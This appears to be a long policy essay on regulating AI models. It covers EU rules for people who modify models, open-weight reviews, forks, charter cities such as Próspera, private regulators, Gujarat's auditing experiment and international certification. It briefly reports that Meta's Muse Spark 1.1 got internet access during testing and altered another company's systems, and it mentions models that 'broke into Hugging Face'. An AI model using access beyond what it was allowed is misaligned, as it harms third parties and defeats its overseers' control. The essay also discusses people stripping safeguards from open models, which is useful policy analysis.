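Two companies could also stay below the systemic-risk threshold by dividing the training. Suppose one publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.15 × 10²⁵ is over the threshold, but the second company added less than a third. According to Hacker and Holweg, an earlier proposal would have made the second company a provider for taking the total over the threshold. The final test for modifiers has no such clause. The Commission could still designate the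 model as a systemic risk. Its priorities for 2026 included a review of the computing threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent applies regardless of computing power. It gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the legislators' reasoning. Nobody may market a system intended for this purpose, or one that predictably does it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A publisher must plan for people bypassing those safeguards without significant technical changes, which suggests that it need not stop everyone who retrains the model. A business that removes the safeguards to make such images itself breaks the law.

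### Rules for people who modify models

Hacker and Holweg would keep the Commission's test and add a short, structured risk check. If it found a major new risk, the modifier would become a provider, no matter how little computing the change took. Retraining on well-kept industrial data would usually pass, but connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's files might fail, even though that involves no retraining. The original developer would test the base model, the modifier would test the altered one, and a public database would list both.

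This would catch the $125 change, but every company that adjusted a model would have to do the check. Some would get it wrong, since even a small, apparently harmless round of retraining can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly. Someone who altered a model to misuse it would skip the check, although a regulator could then punish them for that.

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches. In one, a government could regulate modifiers directly, which reaches the people who create the new risk. But the researchers count more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently altered versions of others, and the costs would fall most heavily on start-ups.

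A government could instead make the original developers guard against modification. This would keep the number of regulated companies small, but many of the obvious measures, such as monitoring customers' fine-tuning, are impractical once the weights are public. Larch could also set up a subsidiary to do any retraining that the law forbade Larch itself to do.

Relying on voluntary guidance and ordinary negligence law would be the least burdensome approach, but a victim would have to trace the harm to a particular change and prove that whoever made it was careless.

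Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and duties on original developers, and regulating modifiers only if evidence of harm builds up. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models in 2025, though this may be partly because reports of misuse rarely mention whether the model had been altered. If governments do regulate modifiers, Williams and colleagues suggest covering people who knowingly and significantly weaken a regulated model's safeguards, or who have another reason to think their change creates an unacceptable risk. Those people would have to register and show that they had kept the risk acceptable.

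The trigger for knowingly weakening safeguards seems the most workable of these proposals. Knowledge is often hard to prove, but many people who modify models advertise what they have done. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* describes thousands of models on Hugging Face labelled "abliterated", meaning someone has deliberately removed their safeguards. The rule would also cover safety researchers who remove a model's safeguards to test it, so it would need a quick way to approve them.

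### Where enforcement can still work

Hosting sites are the easiest place to regulate first, because a few of them distribute most open models. A government could require them to remove models that fail a safety test, or to verify who uploads altered ones. But uploaders can change sites. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. 404 Media reported that by July users had reposted about 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. A rule covering every large site would prevent that move, though people could still share files directly.

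Cloud providers can refuse to offer a banned model as a ready-made service. It is harder for them to stop a customer who rents an empty server and loads the model privately, unless they inspect what their customers run. Someone with a good graphics card can run a small model without a cloud provider.

Businesses are much easier to reach because they have addresses, assets and reputations. The bank would probably stop using Osier's version if a regulator told it to. Victims may soon have a claim against Osier too. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under the new Product Liability Directive. But the directive does not cover free software supplied outside commercial activity, so a hobbyist who posted the $125 version would not be strictly liable. Legitimate businesses are also not the users governments worry about most.

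Larch could put more into its licence. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that publishers reserve a right to audit modifiers, restrict what they may change and make them pay any fines their breaches cause. A small publisher can lose its open-source exemption by adding such terms, although the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions for safety. Larch has no exemption to lose, so it could add them freely. The terms would give Larch some control over Osier, which has signed contracts and money in the bank, but very little over an anonymous modifier.

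The Centre for Future Generations also suggests protecting specialised data. For example, the data needed to retrain a model for a dangerous biological task may be harder to get than the model itself. Protecting that data could slow down someone who wanted to add an ability, but it would not stop someone who only wanted to remove the model's refusals.

### Should Washington review open models?

The White House's voluntary review scheme apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group. They were fighting suggestions from some officials that Washington would restrict Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees that banning all open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks open models should not have the exemption from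 safety checks that the campaign won for them.

During security testing, a configuration error gave Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt the new model from the tests the old one would face.

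Critics reply that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too. This answer is not very strong, because a company that hosts its model can close the account of anyone who does so. But the critics' objection applies only to deliberate misuse. Most users run a model much as they receive it, and reviewers could test whether it is likely to attack someone's computers by accident. To assess the risk of misuse, reviewers could remove the safeguards themselves and test the resulting model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

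A review also needs some consequence for models that fail. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that an American ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, because copies spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and points out that Hugging Face and the big cloud companies are subject to American law. The comparison is weak because nobody can copy a gun for free. Still, a ban would keep a dangerous model out of ordinary products and make it harder for casual users to find. That would help a good deal against common fraud, but much less against a group planning a biological attack, which needs only one copy.

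MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach developers and data centres abroad, and looks to cooperation with China. He thinks Washington would have more leverage if every model, open or closed, had to pass a review before entering the American market. The large Chinese developers want American business customers, so a required review could influence what they publish. The strongest argument for reviewing open models before release is that nobody can recall them afterwards.

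### What forks did for software users

Forks can also protect users from the company that made the original. Elastic, which makes the search software Elasticsearch, dropped its open-source licence in January 2021 to stop Amazon from selling the software as a service without contributing enough in return. Amazon developed the last open version into a rival called OpenSearch. In August 2024 Elastic added an open-source licence again.

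Redis, whose database software many websites use for fast storage, did much the same in March 2024. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced a fork called Valkey, backed by Amazon, Google and Oracle. Redis restored an open-source option in May 2025.

The timing suggests that the forks put pressure on both companies, but neither described it quite that way. Elastic's founder said the restrictive licence had worked, because Amazon was now committed to its own version and customers no longer confused the two. Redis's chief executive also thought the licence change had achieved its aim, but admitted that it had damaged relations with users and contributors. Both companies returned to open source with a licence stricter than their original terms, which requires anyone who offers an altered version online to share the changes.

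A fork doesn't always have this effect. HashiCorp restricted the licence of its infrastructure software Terraform in 2023, and a fork called OpenTofu soon appeared. HashiCorp still hadn't restored the old licence when IBM bought the company in early 2025.

### Forks of AI models

DeepSeek's R1 avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published an altered version called R1 1776. Its staff had identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model on some 40,000 prompts about them. Perplexity reported that the new version answered these questions and was about as good at mathematics as the original.

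The EU's lenient test for modifiers is useful here because it would not cover Perplexity's change. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a modifier would have to use about 10²⁴ to meet the test. Training once on Perplexity's examples would take only about 10²⁰, a ten-thousandth of that, even if each example were 10,000 tokens long. A computing threshold strict enough to cover the $125 change would also have covered Perplexity's. A rule against knowingly weakening safeguards might not have, if it defined safeguards as protections against serious harm.

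R1 1776 gave users an alternative but doesn't seem to have changed DeepSeek's behaviour. When DeepSeek updated R1 that May, an independent tester found the new version less willing to criticise the Chinese government. DeepSeek has to obey Chinese law whatever foreign users prefer, whereas Elastic and Redis were free to change their terms.

Model forks also put less lasting pressure on the original developer than software forks do. Amazon has the source code of OpenSearch and can keep improving it with a team of engineers. Perplexity had DeepSeek's weights, but not its training data or the means to produce the next model cheaply. If a publisher stops releasing weights, its users keep the old version, which falls further behind newer models each month.

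The old version can still be very valuable. A company running a downloaded model would not have lost it in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to switch off Fable. The Centre for Future Generations warns that Europeans who rely on Chinese open models are exchanging one dependency for another. They do depend on China for future releases, but Beijing can't switch off a copy already running in Lyon. A supplier or government that knows this has less to gain from threatening to cut users off.

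Forks therefore work best against terms that users dislike, such as high prices, censorship or the risk of losing access. The victims of a cyberattack can't protect themselves by switching to a fork, because the attacker picks the model. A hospital might prefer a fork with stronger safeguards, but the attacker would choose one with none.

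## Charter cities and private regulators

A fork lets users switch to another version of a model. Similarly, the economist Paul Romer proposed building new cities with better laws and letting people decide whether to move there. Developers unhappy with one AI safety regime might then move to a city with better or weaker rules. A related proposal would let developers stay where they are and choose among private regulators licensed by the government.

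### Romer's new cities

In *Technologies, Rules, and Progress*, Romer (2010) argued that the main limit on living standards this century will be how well people can discover and adopt new rules, rather than scarce resources or technology. Reforming a whole country is hard because many people benefit from its existing rules. A government could instead set aside empty land for a new city and write its charter. The rules would then apply only to people who chose to move there.

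Romer described these cities as "special reform zones" at a Council on Foreign Relations event. In his 2009 TED talk, *Why the world needs charter cities*, he suggested that a coalition of nations could govern one. The host country would provide the land, and a foreign government with a good reputation would guarantee the charter. Hong Kong and China's special economic zones partly inspired the idea, according to the Center for Global Development.

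An ordinary special economic zone is usually an industrial area where companies pay lower taxes or import parts without duty, but the country's courts, police and most of its regulations still apply. Larch would save on tax there but still have to follow the national AI safety law, whereas a charter city could have a different safety law.

### Shenzhen and the typical zone

China created a special economic zone in Shenzhen in 1980, when about 300,000 people lived in the area. By the 2020 census, the population was more than 17 million. Jin Wang (2013) compared Chinese municipalities that received zones at different times and found that the zones attracted foreign investment without crowding out domestic investment. Wages also rose by more than the local cost of living. But later zones brought smaller benefits and distorted firms' choice of location more.

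Shenzhen is unusual among special economic zones, of which the UN's trade and development body counted nearly 5,400 worldwide in 2019. Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong (2019) studied zones in 22 emerging countries, estimating growth from satellite measurements of light at night because few zones publish reliable figures. They found that growth was hard to sustain, that generous tax breaks made little difference, and that larger zones did better.

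Shenzhen also had Hong Kong next door and a national government that wanted it to succeed. Above all, it offered an escape from a planned economy that had left little room for private business. California's AI law is far less restrictive than that economy was, so a developer would gain far less by escaping it.

### Próspera

Honduras has come closest to trying Romer's idea. Congress passed a law in 2011 with his encouragement. He withdrew the next year after the government made a deal with investors without telling the commission that was supposed to oversee the project. The Supreme Court struck down the law in October 2012. Congress then removed four of the judges who had voted against it, amended the constitution and, in 2013, passed a new law that allowed zones called ZEDEs to have their own taxes, courts and regulators, although Honduran criminal law still applied.

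Próspera, a ZEDE on the Caribbean island of Roatán, launched in 2020. A company registered in Delaware runs it, with money from funds linked to the American investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. No foreign government guarantees its charter, although Romer had wanted one to.

Residents join by signing a contract. A company in a regulated industry, such as medicine or construction, has much more choice over its rules than it would in the EU's sandboxes. It can adopt the rules of any of about three dozen countries, or write its own and ask the zone's council to approve them.

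Companies in these industries must also carry liability insurance. An insurer that must pay when a clinic injures a patient has an incentive to inspect clinics and to charge risky ones more or refuse to cover them. But that incentive is weaker for the largest harms. If a policy pays out at most $100 million, an AI accident that does $100 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $100 million.

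The zone attracted several businesses offering experimental gene therapies. Minicircle, an American start-up, sold injections of DNA carrying the gene for follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. American regulators had not approved the treatment. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson travelled to Roatán in 2023 for the injections, which reportedly cost about $25,000.

Minicircle could escape American drug rules by operating in Próspera because its customers came to the clinic, chose the treatment and bore most of the risk themselves. An AI developer there would have to send its model's answers to customers abroad, so rules based on where a product is sold would still apply. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack would also not have agreed to the risk.

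### The repeal and the $10.8 billion claim

Many Hondurans thought the zones gave away national territory, and residents of Crawfish Rock, the village next to Próspera, feared losing their land. Xiomara Castro campaigned against the zones and became president in January 2022. That April, Congress voted unanimously to repeal the 2013 law.

That December, Próspera's owner filed a claim against Honduras for about $10.8 billion, roughly a third of the country's GDP that year, under the trade agreement between the United States and Central America. The company argued that Honduras had promised investors 50 years of legal stability. The case went to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and governments.

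In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start. Honduras had left ICSID the month before, but leaving doesn't cancel existing cases. Honduras rejoined on 16 August 2026 under a new president, Nasry Asfura, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto tras casi dos años* (2026).

Rejoining did not restore the zones. Cruz (2026), in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, wrote in September that they "remain legally void". El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) reported in June that Próspera was still expanding on Roatán despite the court's rulings, and that its owner's claim for compensation over the loss of its legal basis was going ahead.

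A developer considering a zone would worry about the repeal, since Próspera had been open for only about two years when Congress voted for it. Larch's move cost $2 billion, so at a saving of $0.6 billion a year it would need more than three years to recover that. A zone is most likely to lose its protection after a change of government, and a developer can't move a data centre it has built there.

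The claim shows the opposite danger, that a promise to investors could keep a government from tightening its rules when it needs to. Suppose a small country promised Larch light AI rules for 50 years, and five years later Larch's models became able to help someone make a pathogen. If the government tightened the rules, it could face a claim larger than it could pay. Tribunals often award much less than investors ask for, and the prospect of a claim didn't stop the Honduran Congress from passing its repeal. But other governments may be more reluctant now that they have seen how much a repeal might cost.

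A host country could exempt safety rules from its promise to keep the zone's laws stable, which would leave it free to respond to new dangers. Developers that came to avoid safety rules would then have little reason to trust the zone, but those that came for reliable courts or quick permits would lose much less.

### Freedom cities, and whether AI developers have come

In March 2023 Donald Trump proposed building up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. The Freedom Cities Coalition, a lobby group with links to Próspera, later promoted legislation for zones where companies could avoid some federal rules, such as those on drug trials and nuclear reactors. Nobody has built a freedom city so far.

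Moving to a freedom city would help Larch no more than moving to Austin, because the AI laws of California and New York would still apply to Larch while it had customers in those states. Congress could use the city's charter to exempt it from state law, but if enough members supported that, they could override the state AI laws for the whole country, and Larch would not need to move.

No charter city appears to have attracted a frontier AI developer. Training a model at California's threshold in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips, which would use roughly 40 megawatts including cooling. The main power plant for the entire Honduran island of Roatán opened with 28 megawatts of capacity. The US government would also have to allow the export of the chips to Honduras.

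Shenzhen is the obvious exception among ordinary zones, because Tencent and Huawei have their headquarters there and both develop large AI models. But they grew there long before China had AI rules to escape, and they have to follow the national rules.

### Regulators that compete for clients

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes letting companies choose their regulator but not the goals of regulation. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but that leaving the details to companies lets them make choices that voters should control.

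In the proposed scheme for private regulators, a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses regulators that can show they achieve them. Every AI company in the field must hire a licensed regulator and can switch to another. The regulators can write rules, inspect their clients and, if the government authorises it, fine them. They are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because any regulator that fails to deliver the required outcomes can lose its licence.

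Suppose the government wants to reduce the risk that frontier models help terrorists make biological weapons. It sets a date by which every developer must hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts grants licences to companies whose tests justify "high confidence" that a model would not give such attackers significant help. The companies decide how to test, and the experts keep checking whether the companies' methods are good enough. Hadfield and Clark hope the guaranteed demand would attract investors and engineers to safety testing, which receives far less money than building AI.

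The scheme could also work across borders without a treaty. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators and three countries. Country A licenses all seven, country B refuses the seventh and country C refuses the first three. A company that hires the fourth regulator can sell in all three countries, while one that hires the first cannot sell in C. A country can therefore refuse to license a lenient regulator and keep out the products it oversees, much as port officials can turn away a badly run ship.

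The success of private regulation depends largely on whether the government can measure the outcome. It can count crashes by self-driving cars, but it can't wait for biological attacks to happen and then count them. Test scores are easier to collect. For example, a Chinese standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. That is simple to check, but a model could pass and still help someone who worded the question differently.

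Frontier AI may also have too few companies for such a market. Suppose a regulator has n clients who each pay the same, and one of them will leave if the regulator reports a serious problem. An honest regulator keeps n − 1 clients. One that hides the problem keeps all n unless the government finds out, in which case it loses its licence and every client. With q as the chance of being found out, hiding the problem pays if

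n × (1 − q) > n − 1,

which means whenever q is below 1/n. A regulator with 15 clients would need to face only a 7% chance of detection to stay honest, but one with two clients would need to face a 50% chance. If half a dozen frontier developers were divided among three regulators, each would have about two.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a field with two or three companies could hardly support several competing regulators. They point to two failures of private or delegated oversight. Credit-rating agencies gave high marks to bad investments before the 2008 financial crisis; they had no formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their mistakes. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, the American aviation regulator had too little money to supervise safety work it had delegated. With private regulators, the government would have fewer organisations to watch,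 perhaps ten instead of a thousand, but it would still have to fund that oversight.

*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model of a regulatory market to compare two ways the government could pay regulators. If it pays them only when they catch unsafe behaviour, they earn nothing once companies behave well, so they have less reason to keep improving their methods. The paper recommends paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. This again requires somebody to discover what the regulators missed.

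### What auditors reported in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had a system with some of these features. From 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire a certified private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. It could also shut plants down, and in one year it had the water or electricity cut off at about a tenth of the plants that researchers later studied.

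Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. About half kept the old system, in which plants chose and paid their auditors. The other half got a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
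3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings had been more accurate earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the independent engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' false readings also tended to fall just below the limit, where they would look plausible. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

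| | Auditors | Independent engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better firms. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut the most.

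The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues expected them to reinforce one another. For example, an auditor assigned at random might still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and repeated readings might do little if a plant could still choose a lenient auditor.

These results are a serious problem for a regulatory market. Hadfield and Clark want companies to be able to switch regulators so that regulators have to compete. In Gujarat, the same freedom let plants look for a lenient auditor. Price competition made things worse. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that should have cost around 40,000 for a typical textile factory, and many auditors seem to have skipped some of the measurements. They kept their licences, which suggests that the power to revoke a licence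 has little effect unless somebody checks the work.

Hadfield and Clark call for the government to check results, so Gujarat's old system was not a full trial of their idea. But AI audits would be harder to check. Two engineers can measure the same chimney and compare numbers, while two teams testing a model for dangerous abilities may disagree because one asked better questions.

### California's AI auditors

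California has tried to create a private market for AI safety checks. In the first version of SB 813, introduced in 2025, the attorney general would have chosen private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone or damaged property, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), listed several weaknesses in the bill. The certifiers would have audited their own independence, and the attorney general could not have changed their plans. The bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself and thought only a few organisations would qualify. Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill.

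The defence in court would have been especially risky because Larch would have had a strong reason to find the most lenient certifier, and the people Larch harmed would have borne the losses from the certifier's mistakes.

By the summer of 2026, the bill no longer contained this defence. Several other Californian bills had included compulsory AI audits, but none had become law with that requirement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Industry groups had objected that there were hardly any qualified AI auditors and no agreed auditing standards. The objection was fair, but few people will train as AI auditors until companies are required to hire them.

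Governor Newsom signed a much weaker version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit, a court can consider that a developer was audited, but the audit doesn't decide the case. CIO Dive reports that a second law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors.

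SB 813 lets developers choose and pay their auditors. The fee has to be a reasonable market rate and can't depend on the audit's results, so a developer can't agree to pay only for a favourable report. But an auditor who wants the developer's business next year still has a reason to be lenient this year, and SB 813 does not provide for anyone to repeat the auditor's tests.

Illinois's compulsory audits could give California's recognised auditors their first steady customers from 2028, but Illinois also lets developers choose their auditor. The draft federal bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan is closer to what Hadfield and Clark describe. It would have a national centre license auditors and suspend bad ones, but developers would still hire the auditors themselves, which they would have to do twice a year.

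Anthropic's October proposal for a state-run fund to pay auditors is closer to the system that worked in Gujarat. California could also assign auditors to developers by lottery and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. With so few qualified auditors, a lottery might send a biology specialist to examine a hacking risk, so the state would need a separate list for each subject. Auditors would also have less reason to invest in better methods if good work didn't win them clients, though Gujarat's bonus for accuracy suggests another way to reward them.

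Developers could pay for audits without choosing the auditor. In 2015 Gujarat's pollution regulator extended random assignment of auditors across the state, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Software now picks each plant's auditor, and the plant pays a fixed fee.

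## Closing the exits through joint standards

California could stop developers from choosing lenient auditors by assigning auditors at random, but a developer could still train its models in a country that required no audits. Governments could take away most of the gain from doing so by agreeing on a minimum standard and refusing to trade in AI with countries that don't enforce it.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

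Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, set out a detailed plan of this kind:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for frontier AI and create an International AI Organization to maintain them.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own developers.
3. The organisation audits countries and certifies those that have adopted the rules and can enforce them.
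4. Certified countries refuse to import AI, or goods made with AI, from uncertified ones.
5. They may also refuse to sell chips and models to uncertified countries.

If Larch moved to an uncertified country to save $0.6 billion a year, it would lose its customers in every certified country at once and might be unable to buy new chips. The move would therefore fail the leaving test by a wide margin.

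The standards might require each country to license big data centres, large training runs and the companies that carry them out. A data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to turn away unlicensed developers. The plan's example threshold for a large model was 10²⁴ training operations, a hundredth of the threshold California adopted two years later. A threshold written into a treaty could go out of date just as quickly.

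The organisation would certify countries rather than companies, mainly to protect secrets. International inspectors inside OpenAI might learn how to build its models and tell a rival government. American officials would therefore inspect OpenAI, and the organisation would inspect the American system of supervision. A small country without its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor its developers.

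International agreements often fail because each member would rather let the others punish violators. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade limits a condition of certification, so a country that kept buying from uncertified developers would lose its own certificate. Members would then enforce the rules by default and would have to act together to stop. But if a very large market left the agreement, others might follow.

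The plan covers only civilian AI, which it defines as everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence. A government could therefore exempt its leading developer by putting the work under its defence ministry. ICT4Peace (2026) raises a related doubt about most current approaches, including computing thresholds, because they assume AI infrastructure stays civilian and identifiable.

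Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to start the process, with governments agreeing on the organisation's structure within six months. Britain held the first AI safety summit in November 2023, and *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) presented the plan again the following March. No government appears to have founded such an organisation since. It would also have little to certify at present, because the plan assumed that leading countries would license frontier developers, whereas the EU and the three American states mostly require tests, documents and reports.

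### How other agreements treat outsiders

The plan borrows from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. Another model is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Apart from port inspections of ships, these systems put pressure on outsiders as follows.

| | What an outsider loses | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation audits | Access to foreign airports for its airlines | Aviation regulators in the countries they fly to |
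| Money-laundering grey list | Some foreign payments and investment | Mostly banks and investors |
| Montreal Protocol | Trade in certain chemicals and products | Customs officials in member countries |

A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results. It can't punish anyone, so countries with large markets do. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessment and can keep out airlines from countries that fall short. After it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States for more than two years, while American airlines could still add flights to Mexico.

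Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, even though the number of passengers grew many thousandfold. Better engines and navigation must explain much of that improvement, so we can't tell from these figures how much the audits contributed.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering. It puts countries with serious weaknesses that have promised to fix them on a grey list, and a few worse cases on a black list. A bank that handles money from a grey-listed country has to worry about fines from its own regulator, so it may check payments more closely or stop handling them, even though FATF doesn't ask its members to punish grey-listed countries.

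Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP, or about $30 billion for an economy of $400 billion. An earlier study by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) used records of payments between banks and found a milder effect. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but sent as many as before. The first estimate seems very large for a measure with no formal penalty. Countries often get onto the list when they are already in trouble, which makes the list's own effect hard to isolate.

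Governments seem to respond to FATF's list. Between 2012 and 2022, the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% to 76%, according to Trager and colleagues, who also warn that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen. A similar list for AI might work without any import ban if insurers, cloud providers and large customers were accountable for the models they dealt with. It would have much less effect on a country whose developers sold mainly at home.

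The Montreal Protocol cut the production of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A country that stayed out could have made cheap CFCs for everyone else, so from 1990 members refused to import them from outsiders. They later refused listed products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Outsiders that showed they were following the rules could qualify for the same treatment as members. These trade limits helped bring in every member of the UN by 2009, as did money for poorer countries and the arrival of affordable substitutes.

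Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. The certification plan has the same difficulty, because it would cover goods that a company merely designed with uncertified AI. A customs officer can find out whether a toy has a chatbot in it, but can't tell from a gearbox which model its engineers consulted. Members could demand paperwork for every stage of production, as buyers of certified timber do, but designers can easily leave a chatbot out of it. The import ban would be much easier to enforce against AI services and products that run a model.

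### A floor that importing countries enforce

Governments could start with something simpler than certification, such as a single safety check for frontier models agreed by a group of countries. The check would cover whether a model can help with a biological attack or a major cyberattack, and whether its developer keeps the weights secure and reports incidents. If the developer's home country carried out the check, the others would accept the result. Otherwise, the first member country where the developer wants to sell would do it at the developer's expense and share the result. The tax top-up assigns responsibility in the same order, but the safety check has to come before the sale.

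Alder, an imaginary developer, is based in a country with no AI safety law and can choose whether to request a safety check before launching. The check takes three months and delays the launch everywhere. If Alder launches without one, it can sell in non-member countries immediately, but member countries make it wait five months while their inspectors examine an unfamiliar model. Alder expects to earn $100 million a month, $80 million of it from member countries.

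By skipping the advance check, Alder gains three months of sales to non-members, worth $60 million. It loses two months of sales to members, worth $160 million, so it should ask for the check. More generally, with d as the delay for an advance check, D as the delay at the border and s as the members' share of revenue, the advance check pays if

s > d/D,

which is 60% here. (The figures are invented and leave out the inspectors' fee.) If both checks took three months, Alder would never lose by skipping the first one, so the extra wait does most of the work.

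Members therefore have a reason to make the wait long, and some might do so to protect their own developers. Trade law limits this. Trager and colleagues explain that a country defending a trade restriction at the World Trade Organization may have to show that no reasonably available alternative restricts trade less. An international standard would help it show this, but a five-month queue in which no inspectors were working would be hard to defend.

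Suppose Alder offers a hosted model that can find weaknesses in hospital software. French inspectors discover this ability and refuse to let Alder sell the service until it adds a filter. Alder complies in France but leaves the filter off elsewhere. A criminal in a non-member country can then use the unfiltered service to attack a hospital in Lyon. Members could close this gap by requiring Alder to filter the service for all its customers before selling to any in member countries. Alder would probably agree if member countries supplied 80% of its revenue, but perhaps not if they supplied 20%.

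Now suppose Alder publishes the model's weights on the day it finishes training. It has nothing to sell in France, so French officials have no sale to delay. They can stop local businesses from using the model, but they can't keep it from the criminal. Refusing to sell chips to Alder's country might slow its next model without affecting this one.

The floor also does not cover models that Alder has not yet put on sale, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Only Alder's own government could regulate Alder's testing and its decision to publish. Certification has an advantage because the trade limits would apply to the whole country, which would give its government a reason to regulate both.

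### Bans and speed limits

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a way to review models.

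The bill would direct the United States to seek agreements with other countries that prevent superintelligence from being built anywhere (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Until those talks succeeded, the United States would be the only strict country in the two-government game. The think tank ITIF (2026) objects to the ban itself, arguing that more capable AI could speed up medicine and research and lower costs for families. The sponsors could accept these benefits and still think the risk too high, so they disagree with ITIF mainly about how large the harm could be.

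An earlier Sanders bill puts more pressure on outsiders. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. It would also restrict exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to a summary by congress.wiki (2026). Developers could otherwise respond to the moratorium by building in Abu Dhabi, but under the restriction Abu Dhabi would need similar laws to get the chips. The restriction resembles the export step in the certification plan, except that the United States alone would judge other countries' laws. The bill has not advanced since March.

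The leading companies made their own proposals on 30 November. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present these limits as a way to preserve human control. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check on developers or what would happen to a developer that ignored the limit.

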